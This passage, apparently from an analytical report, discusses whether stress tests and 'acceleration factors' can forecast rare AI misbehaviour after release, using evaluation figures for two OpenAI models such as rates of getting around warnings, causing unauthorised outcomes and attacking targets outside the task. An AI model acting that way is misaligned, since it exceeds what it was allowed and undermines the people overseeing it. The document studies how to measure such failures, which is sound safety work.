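| Simulated coding tasks from real work: serious misbehaviour | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Workplace barriers: trying to get around a warning | 64% | 19% |
| Workplace applications, no confirmation policy: unauthorised or harmful outcomes | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Hardest cyber tasks: attacking a planted target outside the task | 55.4% | 0% |
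| AISI's simulation: completing an unauthorised attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra does better than Sol in the first four rows and worse in the last. OpenAI warns that its deliberately difficult tests don't represent typical use. The coding simulation most closely resembles actual use, but OpenAI considers it a guide to risk inside the company, not a direct measure of risk for outside customers.

Dividing the AISI result by the coding result gives a ratio of about 47 for Sol and 465 for Astra. For the planted target, the ratio is about 410 for Sol and zero for Astra. These ratios are not acceleration factors, since the tests count different kinds of misbehaviour, but they show that applying an earlier model's factor to a later one can mislead. A developer who applied Sol's ratio of 410 to Astra's result of zero on the planted target would have predicted no serious flags in the coding simulation,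 but Astra received 34.

### What would validate an acceleration factor

A usable acceleration factor has to describe the same failure under stress and in use, and the developer has to state the predicted rate before measuring it. Otherwise the developer can too easily adjust the definition of a failure, or the stress level, until the prediction and the measurement agree. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes simulated deployment as a checkable forecast of this kind, in which developers publish expected rates of misbehaviour before release and compare them with what users encounter. OpenAI's coding simulation could serve as such a forecast. If it is accurate and flags occur independently, another 54,218 real tasks from the same mix should produce between about 18 and 50 serious flags, so a count of 100 would refute the forecast.

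Developers can check a factor, like the straight line for blended models, on failures common enough to count. Suppose a stressed test and its factor predict one failure in 10,000 ordinary runs. In 60,000 ordinary runs, the developer would expect six failures, or 18 if the true rate is three times higher. If the developer accepts the prediction when there are ten or fewer failures, they would reject a correct prediction about 4% of the time and accept one that is three times too low about 3% of the time. A factor that fails this check is not worth extrapolating to rarer failures.

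The check should include kinds of failure that were not used to estimate the factor. For instance, developers who estimate it from leaked passwords and insecure code could test whether it also predicts wrongful deletions. Similarly, AISI considers its own method of reconstructing past incidents valuable, but says that finding failures no earlier model has shown remains an urgent open problem.

A factor also needs a record across models. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for a development method that has succeeded in all of n past projects. Starting from ignorance, the probability that it succeeds in the next one is

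(n + 1)/(n + 2)

If an acceleration factor has predicted well for all ten models tried so far, the formula gives a 92% chance that it will predict well for the eleventh. To reach 99%, the factor would have to predict well for 98 models out of 98. The formula assumes that the models are similar and independent, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that software engineers have no convincing measure of similarity.

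Field data are necessary because a simulation can leave out part of what happens in use. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests customer-service agents before release. The simulation uses artificial responses in place of every tool that could change a customer's data, so it can't reveal failures in the systems behind those tools. Nubank uses it to screen out bad candidates and relies on live evaluation to decide what to deploy. An AF estimated only against a simulation would also fail to account for whatever the simulation leaves out.

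### Whether an empirical law could be enough

Hardware engineers sometimes accept an empirical acceleration law based only on its track record, and AI developers could in principle build such a record faster. They can run millions of trials on dozens of old model versions without waiting for parts to wear out. A widely used model also produces field data quickly. At ten million requests a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens about ten times a day, whereas AT&T's battery problems took years to appear. Developers would still have to detect those failures, and subtle lies are harder to detect than crashes.

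There is also some evidence that neural networks have the continuity that Littlewood and Strigini found missing in conventional software. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) reports that their performance declines only gradually as inputs move away from their training data. However, the leading image classifiers of the time failed on more than 1% of even familiar images, so a smooth decline at those rates is little evidence about failure rates near one in a million. Reichherzer and colleagues' extrapolations were mostly accurate at much lower rates, but they covered only short pieces of code from a single model family. A law also doesn't have to give the exact AF, because a dependable lower limit is enough for a safety claim.

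The first objection to an empirical law is that models change often. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it makes the program, and that only a long run without a failure from the repair can restore confidence. A new model version changes far more than a repair does. By December 2026, three months after Astra's release, AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Sol failed every attempt to break into a simulated company network, while both Astra versions succeeded in every completed run. The test measured skill with safeguards off, not misbehaviour, but it shows that a rate can go from zero to 100% between versions. A law fitted to earlier models would have had no successes to extrapolate from.

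Users also change what they send. Suppose one request in ten million contains a prompt that makes a model fail half the time. The prompt adds one failure in 20 million requests. If someone posts it online and one request in 10,000 then contains it, it adds one failure in 20,000 requests, a thousand times as many, though the model is unchanged. Any AF measured before the post is now too high. Hardware engineers rarely face this problem, because washing-machine owners, for example, don't search for loads that destroy the motor and share them with other owners.

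Adaptive users matter most for deliberate misuse, where past use is a poor guide to what attackers will try next. For accidental failures in a stable task, such as sorting a company's invoices, the mix of inputs may change slowly enough for a measured acceleration factor to stay useful. The developer would still have to check the factor for each new model version, and the ordinary runs needed for that check reduce the number of runs the stressed test saves.
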